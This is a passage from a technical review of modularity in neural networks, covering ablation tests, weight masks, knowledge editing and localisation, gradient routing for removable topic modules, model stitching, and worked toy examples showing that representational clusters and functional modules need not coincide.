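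Better evidence comes from pairs of tasks that the linear map should fail to separate, because both tasks require comparing two stimuli. One pair combined DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and the other combined it with a version in which the network must ignore a second sensory channel. Even with the most favourable settings, the map scored no more than 0.05 on either pair in softplus networks and almost exactly zero in tanh networks. The networks receive a separate input signal for each task, so a map that merely picked up on this signal could have separated these pairs as well.

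Saha and colleagues ran further controls on ten tanh networks trained on a different problem. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, together with a signal saying which of the two to report. Neither groups of neurons nor rotations separated the two decisions, but linear maps did. Subtracting the average accuracies after each ablation from the intact 87% gives this damage matrix, in percentage points:

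| Subspace ablated | Motion decisions | Colour decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 36 | 4 |
| Colour | 3 | 31 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 |

Each decision has two possible answers, so a loss of 36 points reduces the network almost to guessing. The last row is flat, which suggests that the remaining directions hold something both decisions use.

In the control experiments, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. For each network, the researchers also made 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. These maps, which play the same role as randomly chosen neurons, averaged 0.0009. Maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.01, so flexibility alone does not produce the result.

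The same networks show that a variable can be read out from a direction the network barely relies on. Using linear regression, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the motion evidence and another that predicted the colour evidence, each accounting for about 77% of the variation. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The motion subspace that did matter had many more dimensions, as the index rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20.

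The controls do not answer one part of the objection. The researchers choose which two tasks to separate, and the method finds a way to separate them if the network permits one. This shows that one computation can be damaged while the other is spared, but not that the network is made up of these parts, since other pairs of tasks might divide the same activations differently.

### Vision and language models

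Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and meaning dissociate in language models under ablation, but their test was much weaker than the one for recurrent networks. They used pairs of sentences that shared either structure or meaning to train a map that divides a model's activations into a syntactic and a semantic subspace. They then checked which sentences were nearest neighbours in each.

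In one test, one sentence with the original's structure was hidden among 70 paraphrases. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the semantic subspace ranked the structural match first only about 6% as often as the syntactic subspace did. In the opposite test, with one paraphrase among 70 structural matches, the syntactic subspace ranked the paraphrase first about a third as often as the semantic subspace did. When the map could only reorder neurons, these ratios were 67% and 84%, so the subspaces were much less distinct.

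Comparing sentences within one subspace excludes the other from the comparison, but the model never has to produce text with part of its activations missing. In their discussion of limitations, Saha and colleagues suggest testing the behaviour of vision models by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but still judges textures correctly.

### Weight masks

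An earlier method looked for separable parts among the weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that grouping neurons can hide separate computations, because two computations may pass through the same neuron but use different weights. They compared neurons to wires, which only carry signals.

Their method starts with a trained network and freezes its weights. It then multiplies each weight by a mask value of 1, which keeps the weight, or 0, which removes it:

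new weight = old weight × mask value

Every weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. The researchers train these probabilities on one subtask, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. A penalty pushes the probabilities down, so a weight tends to be kept only if it is needed for the subtask. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient for training, so they use a smooth approximation to calculate how to adjust the probabilities. The final mask either keeps or removes each weight entirely, because fractional values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

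The surviving weights are enough to perform the subtask, but this is limited evidence, because choosing which weights to delete is a kind of training and might create a solution that the intact network never used. Csordás and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the rest. If the network then fails at the subtask but can still perform another, the removed weights were needed specifically for the first.

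They used masks to test whether a network specialises, meaning that it uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights, meaning that it applies the same weights whenever it needs the same function. In networks that added or multiplied two-digit numbers, the masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With only the addition weights left, a feed-forward network tended to add even when its input specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers in the same situation, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

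Researchers tested whether networks reuse computations by training them to add two pairs of numbers, with separate input and output neurons for each pair. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. After the researchers removed the weights that a recurrent network used for the first pair, its accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. Removing the weights for the second pair instead left accuracy at 99% on the first pair and 2% on the second. Feed-forward networks showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with about 20% accuracy on the damaged pair and more than 90% on the other.

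This is a nearly perfect double dissociation between two learned copies of addition. A double dissociation can therefore show that two mechanisms are separate, but not that they compute different things. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They suggest that networks have difficulty routing data from different places into one mechanism because the same weights must both move and transform the data.

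The method also revealed separate weights for cases that follow the same rule. In one experiment, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other commands appeared in combinations. In a recurrent network, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and accuracy fell sharply on combinations that included "jump". The original network could handle those combinations, so it must have relied on weights specific to them instead of one general rule.

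Training masks on all but one of ten classes revealed which weights in image classifiers only the missing class needed. Removing those weights reduced accuracy substantially on that class and only slightly on the others. When the missing class was aeroplanes, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

Saha and colleagues' procedure is similar but works on directions in activation space instead of individual weights. Both methods keep the trained network fixed, use chosen tasks to locate a part, and remove that part to see what fails. Neither tests the effect of retraining the part. Csordás and colleagues warn that, in the networks that both added and multiplied, the separation might be too weak to stop new training on one operation from damaging the other.

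## Independent replaceability: removing, retraining or swapping one part

Independent replaceability is a stricter requirement than causal separability. The rest of the network must keep working, with its weights unchanged, when someone removes, retrains or swaps a part.

After deleting neurons, researchers sometimes briefly retrain the remaining ones to recover lost performance. A test of independent replaceability rules out this retraining, because if the network needs it, the remaining neurons have had to adjust and the deleted part was not independent of them.

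### Separate modifiability

In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001) set a similar requirement for mental processes. He counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this for parts A and B, an experimenter needs two factors, F and G, usually experimental manipulations. Changing F must affect A but not B, and changing G must affect B but not A.

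Suppose a person must say whether a faint light is on. A sensory process represents what the eyes take in, and a decision process determines whether the evidence is good enough for a "yes". Changing the brightness should affect only the sensory process, and changing the reward for a correct "yes" should affect only the decision process. Signal detection theory aims to measure each process separately, using how often the person says "yes" when the light is on and when it is off. Sternberg calls such measures pure because each reflects only one process.

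Other measures are composite. Reaction time, for example, includes the time both processes take, so the experimenter also needs a rule for how the two times combine. If they add up, and one change adds 40 milliseconds while the other adds 30, making both changes should add 70. Scores on language-model tests are usually composite too. A physics question requires reading as well as physics, so a lower score does not show which ability has changed.

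Sternberg also requires each part to stay the same across the whole appropriate range of the factor that affects the other part. A double dissociation typically tests only the removal of each part. To meet his standard, a model's arithmetic would have to stay intact when researchers weaken, strengthen or rewrite the part that supports grammar. Researchers can also exchange the part itself in a network, which they cannot do with a person's decision process.

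*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, grants that his hypotheses about modules imply certain patterns in the data. But experimenters usually want to reason in the opposite direction, from the data to the number of modules, and the patterns that are most valuable for one purpose are not the most valuable for the other.

### Two perfect networks with incompatible parts

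Two tiny networks each have an encoder that turns an input x into an activation and a decoder that turns the activation back into x. Network 1 encodes x as x and decodes it unchanged. Network 2 encodes x as −x, and its decoder flips the sign back. Both reproduce every input. The table shows what happens when network 1's decoder stays the same and only the decoder's input changes.

| What feeds network 1's decoder | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 | Squared error |
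|---|---|---|---|
| Its own encoder | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing (activation set to 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2's encoder | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Swapping in an encoder from a network that performs perfectly does more harm here than removing the encoder. Training rewards only correct output, which a network can produce with either sign.

An ablation test would not reveal this problem. If each network had a second encoder and decoder for another number, y, with no connection to the first pair, deleting the x encoder's output would ruin the decoding of x but not y, and deleting the y encoder's output would do the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet swapping in the other network's x encoder would still produce an error of 4. A replaceable part needs a stable interface, meaning that every version of the part follows the same convention for what its outputs represent.

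Retraining a part in place is easier than swapping it. If a researcher trains a new encoder for network 1 with the old decoder frozen, the new encoder can reach zero error only by outputting x, so it ends up with the old convention. Two separately trained transformers can differ in many more ways than a sign, because the convention has to cover the residual stream, where concepts may lie along any direction.

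### Locating a fact and changing it

Changing one fact in a language model is a small-scale replacement, since the new answer should appear and everything else should stay the same. Meng and colleagues had popularised a two-step approach of finding where the model stores the fact and then editing the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

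To locate a fact, they used Causal Tracing, a form of patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

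If the restored probability were 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect means that those activations carry information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues edited facts mainly with ROME, which changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly before editing. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite at that layer.

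The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The relation between tracing and editing success may be weak partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so at most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the relation was also weak for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar subjects unchanged. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and changing the editing problem to resemble tracing more closely. Across these problems and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

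Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can then override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. They do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it had helped to show that feed-forward layers in the early-to-middle part of the model matter for facts, particularly at the last token of the subject's name. But finding where information travels does not establish where an edit will work.

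Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the kind of localisation matters. Methods based only on the final output may select the parts that extract an answer and put it into words, and changing those parts leaves the stored fact intact. Guo and colleagues looked for the layers that first add the fact to the subject's vector. For a dataset that linked athletes to their sports, they trained probes at each layer, then fine-tuned only the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest.

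In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits held up better when the question changed to multiple choice. They were also harder to undo. When the researchers retrained a model on half the facts they had edited, the other half came back more slowly or not at all. Edits guided by output alone were often no better than edits to the whole model. Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but not about localisation in general.

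A successful edit may be poor evidence that the researcher has found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more truthful. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well, so the apparent advantage of the chosen heads had come largely from the weakness of the simple edit. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five of them matched fine-tuning across the model, although none had high probe accuracy.

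The location found for a fact can depend on how the fact is worded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), Causal Tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for one phrasing, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found more agreement between tracing and editing when they averaged over many facts. They compared masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, with ordinary language models. In both types, editing worked best at an early-to-middle feed-forward layer, at the last token of the subject. These layers overlapped with the ones that tracing indicated but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo still chose which layers to edit by trying edits.

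Park and Jo's experiments also show that a replacement made in the right place can still fail if it suits only the first state in which the model uses it. One-token edits worked in both types of model. For longer answers, the models that fill in blanks did much worse, because they passed through partly completed answers for which Park and Jo had not optimised the edit. Including partly completed answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

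This debate is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localisation method to judge another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. It instead fixes where the knowledge will go before the model is trained on the data.

### Training a topic into designated weights

With gradient routing, researchers also choose beforehand where the network will store certain knowledge, so that they can delete it later. During training, a gradient specifies how to adjust each weight to reduce the error on an example. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by zero, or by another number, depending on the example's label. Examples about one topic then update only the weights reserved for that topic.

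In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues first showed this with a network whose encoder compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and whose decoder reconstructed the pictures. They let digits 0 to 4 train the encoder only through one half of these numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the other half. They also penalised large activations. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct digits 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image every time for digits 0 to 4, because that half contained little information about them.

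They then trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and routed words from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons. Deleting these neurons removed much of the model's ability to predict such stories. However, after the deletion they retrained the model for a few steps on other stories to repair the damage, so the experiment does not quite meet the requirement that the rest of the network stay unchanged.

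Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter variant, selective gradient masking, to Wikipedia's biology articles in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer. Training on biology articles used the whole model but updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

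Without its reserved weights, the model was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. This is possible because articles with other labels also contain some biology, and the reserved weights absorbed part of it. Cloud and colleagues had named this effect absorption. Once labelled examples make a part specialise, similar examples without labels mostly update the same part.

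Performance on distant subjects, such as history and geography, fell only slightly, by about as much as it would after a 5% cut in training compute. It fell more on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology. On these subjects, the model did worse than one trained without biology articles, which in turn did worse than one trained normally. Shilov and colleagues expected some loss of this kind, since biology articles also help a model learn about related subjects. Part of the loss may therefore reflect shared knowledge rather than badly chosen weights.

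To check whether knowledge of biology remained elsewhere in the model, the researchers retrained it on a mixture of biology and other text. It took 350 steps to match an ordinary model's performance on biology, the same number as the model trained without any text on biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model whose knowledge of biology had been suppressed only after training took 50 steps. However, these models are small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text rather than whether they could answer questions or carry out tasks.

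Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made the parts easier to remove and combine. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each restricted topic:

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₖEₖ(x)

Each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on text about a restricted topic always updates that topic's module but only sometimes updates the core. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, which trains the core to work with or without it.

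Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models that had never seen the restricted text. They measured performance as a compute ratio, where 0.65 means a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. In an experiment on children's stories, GRAM with only its alien-encounter module switched on scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for the separate model. On general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and the separate models 0.96.

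A ratio of 0.61 is far from zero because the core can still model the language in which the stories are written. Roland and colleagues suspect that such general ability accounts for much of a small model's performance on any topic. In their experiments, with models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between permitted and restricted topics widened as models grew. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends to 32 billion parameters, but routes the updates into small additions to a frozen model.

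The modules could also work together. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, performance on virology stayed the same when the other three modules were on, even though the model had never trained with all of them active. Another method, which fine-tuned a separate small adapter for each topic, did worse when the researchers added several adapters together.

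This is good evidence that a dense network can have removable, combinable parts for particular topics, but the researchers designed the training to produce them, so it does not show that ordinary training does the same. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a permitted one. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports a related pattern for unlearning, which deletes knowledge after training. With the same data and the same three algorithms, models with less entangled representations kept more of their other knowledge for a given amount of forgetting.

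### Stitching and transplanting

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. This comes closer to testing whether a part from another network could take a module's place, which switching the module on and off does not test. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls two models stitchable if the combination matches the accuracy of the model that supplies the later layers. All the original weights must stay frozen, and only a small stitch layer between the two parts is trained. For the sign-flip networks, a stitch layer that multiplies by −1 would be enough.

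The stitch layer might learn part of the task itself, which complicates the evidence. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* therefore compares the stitched vision models with self-stitched controls, in which both halves come from the same model. The stitched models did better than these controls, so the extra layer alone does not explain their performance. Success depended on how the researchers trained the stitch layer, and two common methods failed.

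Language models can share parts in this way too, at least when they are closely related. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined models of different sizes from the same family, with the same tokenizer. The stitch could transfer probes and steering vectors, which are added to activations to change a model's behaviour, from one model to the other, in some cases without further training. This suggests that the two models' ways of representing features differ by little more than a linear map.

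*KLAS* (2026) joined early blocks of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to later blocks of one with 3 billion. Choosing a joint where the two models made similar next-word predictions worked slightly better than choosing it by counting layers. A stitched model of 2.6 billion parameters made the first way scored 0.645 for word overlap with reference answers, while one of 2.7 billion made the second way scored 0.631. The comparison shows that the position of the joint matters, but it doesn't measure how much the stitched models lost relative to the originals.

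*Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026), which proposes moving trained layers between transformers, also relies on the idea that separately trained networks develop similar representations. However, *BioX-Bridge* (2025) notes that a simple stitch layer often suffices within one family of models but is inadequate between different kinds of data, where the representations differ in both meaning and size.

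Another approach fixes the interface before training the decoder. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes stitching with relative representations, in which a network represents each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. If x = 1 is the only reference for the sign-flip networks and similarity is the product of activations, network 1 gives x × 1 = x and network 2 gives (−x) × (−1) = x. The signs cancel, so a decoder trained on these similarities works with either encoder without a stitch layer.

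Stitching replaces a whole range of layers and everything they do. It shows that an early stage of processing in one model can be compatible with a later stage in another, but it does not replace the arithmetic computation while leaving grammar in place. Replacing only arithmetic would require an interface around that computation, just as combining separately trained experts in one model requires an interface around each expert.

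### A test for replaceable parts

A claim that a network has a replaceable part for arithmetic, for example, needs several tests on the same part, with every other weight frozen throughout:

1. Remove the part, and compare the damage with the damage from removing random parts of the same size. Measure performance before any repair by retraining.
2. Replace the part with a version that someone has retrained from a new random start, and then with one from a separately trained network. If the replacement needs a stitch layer, report the layer's size and test the same layer without the new part.
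3. Measure arithmetic after each change, using new problems and different wordings. For a removal, also measure how quickly the ability returns with retraining.
4. Measure everything else after each change, including closely related abilities such as algebra as well as distant ones such as grammar.

Suppose the intact model gets 80% of arithmetic problems right, and removing one part lowers this to 20% while grammar and algebra scores stay the same. If a replacement brings arithmetic back to 78% and leaves the other scores unchanged, the part passes the replaceability test. If arithmetic stays at 20%, the result supports separability but not replaceability. If arithmetic recovers but algebra falls by 15 points, the new part restores arithmetic but has changed something that algebra relies on.

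## Why neither kind of modularity implies the other

The two networks below prove that neither kind of modularity implies the other, and both are small enough to check by hand. One has activations that group by topic but no separate part for any topic, while the other has a separate part for each topic even though its activations do not group.

### Clusters without modules: the doubling network

The doubling network receives a number x, either 1 or −1, and a topic, A or B. It has to output 2x on both topics. It has three neurons, and only the operand neuron, which carries x, affects the output.

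| Input | Topic-A neuron | Topic-B neuron | Operand neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A, x = 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Topic A, x = −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Topic B, x = 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Topic B, x = −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |

The activations group clearly by topic. A probe that subtracts the topic-B neuron from the topic-A neuron gets 3 on topic A and −3 on topic B, so it classifies every input correctly. The two inputs on each topic have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Inputs on different topics have a similarity of 0.1 or −0.1, which averages to zero. Each topic neuron has a domain share of 1.00, the highest possible.

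Setting either topic neuron to zero, or both, leaves every output unchanged. Setting the operand neuron to zero makes the output 0 instead of 2 or −2, so the squared error is 4 on both topics:

| Neuron ablated | Added error on topic A | Added error on topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-A neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Topic-B neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Operand neuron | 4 | 4 |

Removing a subspace instead of individual neurons still damages both topics equally, whichever subspace is chosen. To remove a subspace, a researcher replaces the activations along its directions with their average over all four inputs. The error in the output is then a weighted sum of the neurons' deviations from their averages. Each topic neuron deviates from its average by 1.5, with opposite signs on the two topics. The error therefore has the form c + kx on topic A and −c + kx on topic B, where c and k depend on the directions removed.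 The mean squared error over x = 1 and x = −1 is c² + k² for both topics.

Setting a tilted direction to zero, rather than to its average, can harm one topic more than another. But this happens because the ablation pushes the topic neuron's constant value of 3 into the operand neuron, which never happens in the intact network.

Neither topic has its own replaceable part. Raising the operand neuron's output weight from 2 to 3 makes the network triple x on topic A, but it also triples x on topic B, where the output should still be 2x, and this produces a squared error of 1 on topic B. Giving the topic neurons output weights would not fix this, because they could only add a constant to each topic's output.

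*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that trained systems also carry information they do not use. It cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily indicate how much the property matters for the model's behaviour. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the object.

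### Modules without clusters: the rotated network

The rotated network has two neurons and two outputs. On topic A, it receives a number s, either 1 or −1, and output A has to equal s. On topic B, it receives a number t, also 1 or −1, and output B has to equal t. Only the output for the current topic counts towards the error. The activations of the two neurons are

topic A: s × (0.71, 0.71)

topic B: t × (0.71, −0.71)

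where 0.71 stands for 1/√2, which gives each direction a length of 1. The two directions are perpendicular, and both are 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. The outputs read the activations along the same directions:

output A = 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2

output B = 0.71 × neuron 1 − 0.71 × neuron 2

If s = 1, output A is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as required.

The four possible inputs lie at the corners of a square, with topic A on one diagonal and topic B on the other. This is the exclusive-or pattern, and no straight line can separate the two topics. If both topic-A corners were on one side of a line, the centre of the square would be on that side too, because it lies halfway between them. The centre also lies halfway between the topic-B corners, so the two topics cannot be on opposite sides. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four inputs right.

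Similarity measures do not reveal the topics either. Two different inputs from the same topic have a cosine similarity of −1, while inputs from different topics have a similarity of 0. Each neuron has the same average absolute activation on both topics, so its domain share is 0.50 for each.

Ablating neuron 1 on topic A with s = 1 leaves activations of 0 and 0.71. Output A falls from 1 to 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. On topic B with t = 1, the activations become 0 and −0.71, and output B also falls to 0.5, so the error is again 0.25. By symmetry, the errors are the same for neuron 2 and for inputs of −1.

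Removing topic A's direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along (0.71, 0.71). On topic A, this leaves nothing, so output A is 0 and the squared error is 1. Topic B's direction is perpendicular, so on topic B there is nothing to subtract and the error is 0.

| Part removed | Added error on topic A | Added error on topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
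| Topic A's direction | 1 | 0 |
| Topic B's direction | 0 | 1 |

Removing each direction separately produces a perfect double dissociation that ablating single neurons would miss. The parts are also replaceable, since someone could retrain the weights that send s along topic A's direction, or change output A to give 3s, without affecting topic B.

The topic is still present in the activations. Multiplying the two neurons' activations gives 0.5 on topic A and −0.5 on topic B, so a classifier that can multiply would never be wrong. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a measure that captures this difference. It is called usable information, and it is the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor of a given type can achieve. In the rotated network, usable information about the topic is 0 bits for a linear classifier,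 which can do no better than give each topic a probability of one half on every input. It is 1 bit for a classifier that can multiply activations, the maximum for two equally likely topics.

The tanh networks that Saha and colleagues trained resemble the rotated network, because ablating subspaces separated their tasks but ablating neurons did not. The resemblance is only partial because those networks received a separate signal for each task, and a probe could probably detect that signal.

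### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a more general result about how much a network's function determines its representations. By "function" they mean the mapping from inputs to outputs. They study linear networks with two layers of weights:

h = W₁x, output = W₂h

Let h be the vector of hidden activations and Q be any invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h to Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

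But Q can change how similar two inputs' hidden activations are. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another, which gives a cosine similarity of 0. If Q adds each vector's second entry to its first, the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their similarity rises to 0.71. A researcher could make topic clusters much tighter or looser by stretching or shrinking the directions that distinguish topics, without changing any output.

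The same algebra shows what happens to an ablation. If a matrix P removes some directions from the original hidden layer, QPQ⁻¹ is the matching ablation in the changed network:

W₂Q⁻¹ × QPQ⁻¹ × QW₁x = W₂PW₁x

Both ablated networks therefore give the same output. Saha and colleagues' most permissive level of modularity lets researchers choose what to remove using an invertible linear map with limited distortion. If researchers may use any invertible linear map, without that limit, the two networks have the same damage matrices, however different their clusters look.

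Multiplying by Q does not reach every solution, because a network can also process input directions that are irrelevant to the task. Braun and colleagues' first theorem covers all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error:

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The training data determines U, S and V. The columns of V are the input directions that matter for the task, the columns of U are the output directions they affect, and S contains the strengths of these effects. Here Q no longer has to be square, as long as its columns are linearly independent, and its pseudo-inverse Q⁺ undoes it.

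The other terms describe activity that does not affect the training error. Pᵢ picks out input directions that occur in the data but do not matter for the task, and Pᵤ picks out directions that never occur. Γ₁ and Γ₂ determine how the hidden layer responds to these directions. H denotes the hidden activations for all the training inputs, and Γ₃ reads from hidden directions that no training input activates. Ψ cancels any interference from irrelevant inputs. The Γ matrices can take any values, apart from a condition on Γ₁ that makes this cancellation possible.

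The theorem requires a convex, differentiable measure of error, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. It holds regardless of how the data is structured or how the weights were found.

Since Q and Γ₁ affect the hidden activations, networks that compute the same function can represent inputs with almost any pattern of similarity. For example, Braun and colleagues taught a network where items belong in a hierarchy, and chose optimal weights for which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. Conversely, altering only W₂ changes the network's function but leaves every hidden activation the same.

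Almudévar and Ortega's proof that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity is compatible with this, because they define functional similarity differently. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if both contain the same information about the correct answer. This definition concerns what the best possible output layer could do with each representation, while Braun and colleagues consider what the actual output layer does.

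### What restores the link, and how far

The link between function and similarity returns if the weights also have to be small. Braun and colleagues consider two versions of this requirement, minimising either the sum of all the squared weights or the sum of the squared hidden activations and output weights. In both cases, solutions can differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden activations. These do not affect the similarity between any two inputs, so the training data determines the whole table of similarities.

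But the two versions can give different tables. In the hierarchy example, minimising hidden activations and output weights gave similarities that followed the hierarchy, whereas minimising all the weights gave similarities that reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the arbitrary encoding of the inputs.

Braun and colleagues also looked for pressures that might favour such solutions. Robustness to random changes in the weights was enough, because only solutions with the smallest hidden activations and output weights minimise the expected error. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs were not enough.

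Even this extra constraint does not guarantee that topic clusters and modules coincide, because the rotated network satisfies it. Its inputs are (s, 0) on topic A and (0, t) on topic B, and its output must equal its input. The network rotates the input by 45 degrees in the first layer and rotates it back in the second, and its weights have the smallest possible sum of squares for this task. The training data determines the similarities between inputs, as the theorem requires, but those similarities do not group the inputs by topic, and the two topics remain separable.

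Ordinary networks are not linear, so Braun and colleagues also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its prediction for any training image. They could also change the similarities between inputs, without changing the function at all, by adding neurons with output weights of zero, like the topic neurons in the doubling network.

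A related theorem applies to the final layer of a language model, which computes next-token probabilities by comparing the model's final vector with an output vector for each token. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider two language models that give identical probabilities for every input. If the final vectors and the output vectors vary along every available dimension, an invertible linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. A linear probe can then do equally well on both models, although the distances between inputs' final vectors may differ.

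This guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which the clusters of final vectors are in different places and each model's output vectors match its own arrangement. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so their probabilities converge, but no linear map relates their final vectors. They also found large differences between some trained image classifiers with similar accuracy.

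### Grouping neurons by causes or effects

Researchers had compared representation and function in trained networks before these theorems appeared. In 2022, Lange and colleagues used two measures for their upstream groupings, which reflect what drives a neuron, and two for their downstream groupings, which reflect what it affects:

- **Absolute covariance (upstream)** is high when two neurons' activations change together, in the same or opposite directions.
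- **Input sensitivity (upstream)** is high when the same small changes to the image affect both neurons.
- **Output sensitivity (downstream)** is high when small changes to either neuron would affect the outputs in the same pattern.
- **The loss Hessian (downstream)** is high when a small change to one neuron would alter how strongly the other affects the training error.

In the doubling network, upstream and downstream groupings can disagree. The topic neurons have an absolute covariance of 2.25 with each other and 0 with the operand neuron, so an upstream grouping would put the topic neurons together. But they do not affect the output, so their output sensitivity is 0, which provides no basis for putting them together in a downstream grouping.

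Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without normalisation, which gave eight groupings for each hidden layer of 64 neurons. They expected all eight to be broadly consistent and were surprised that the upstream and downstream groupings disagreed. To see how much of this pattern came from training, they also analysed 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in these networks, but the upstream measures agreed with each other only after training. Training only slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream measures.

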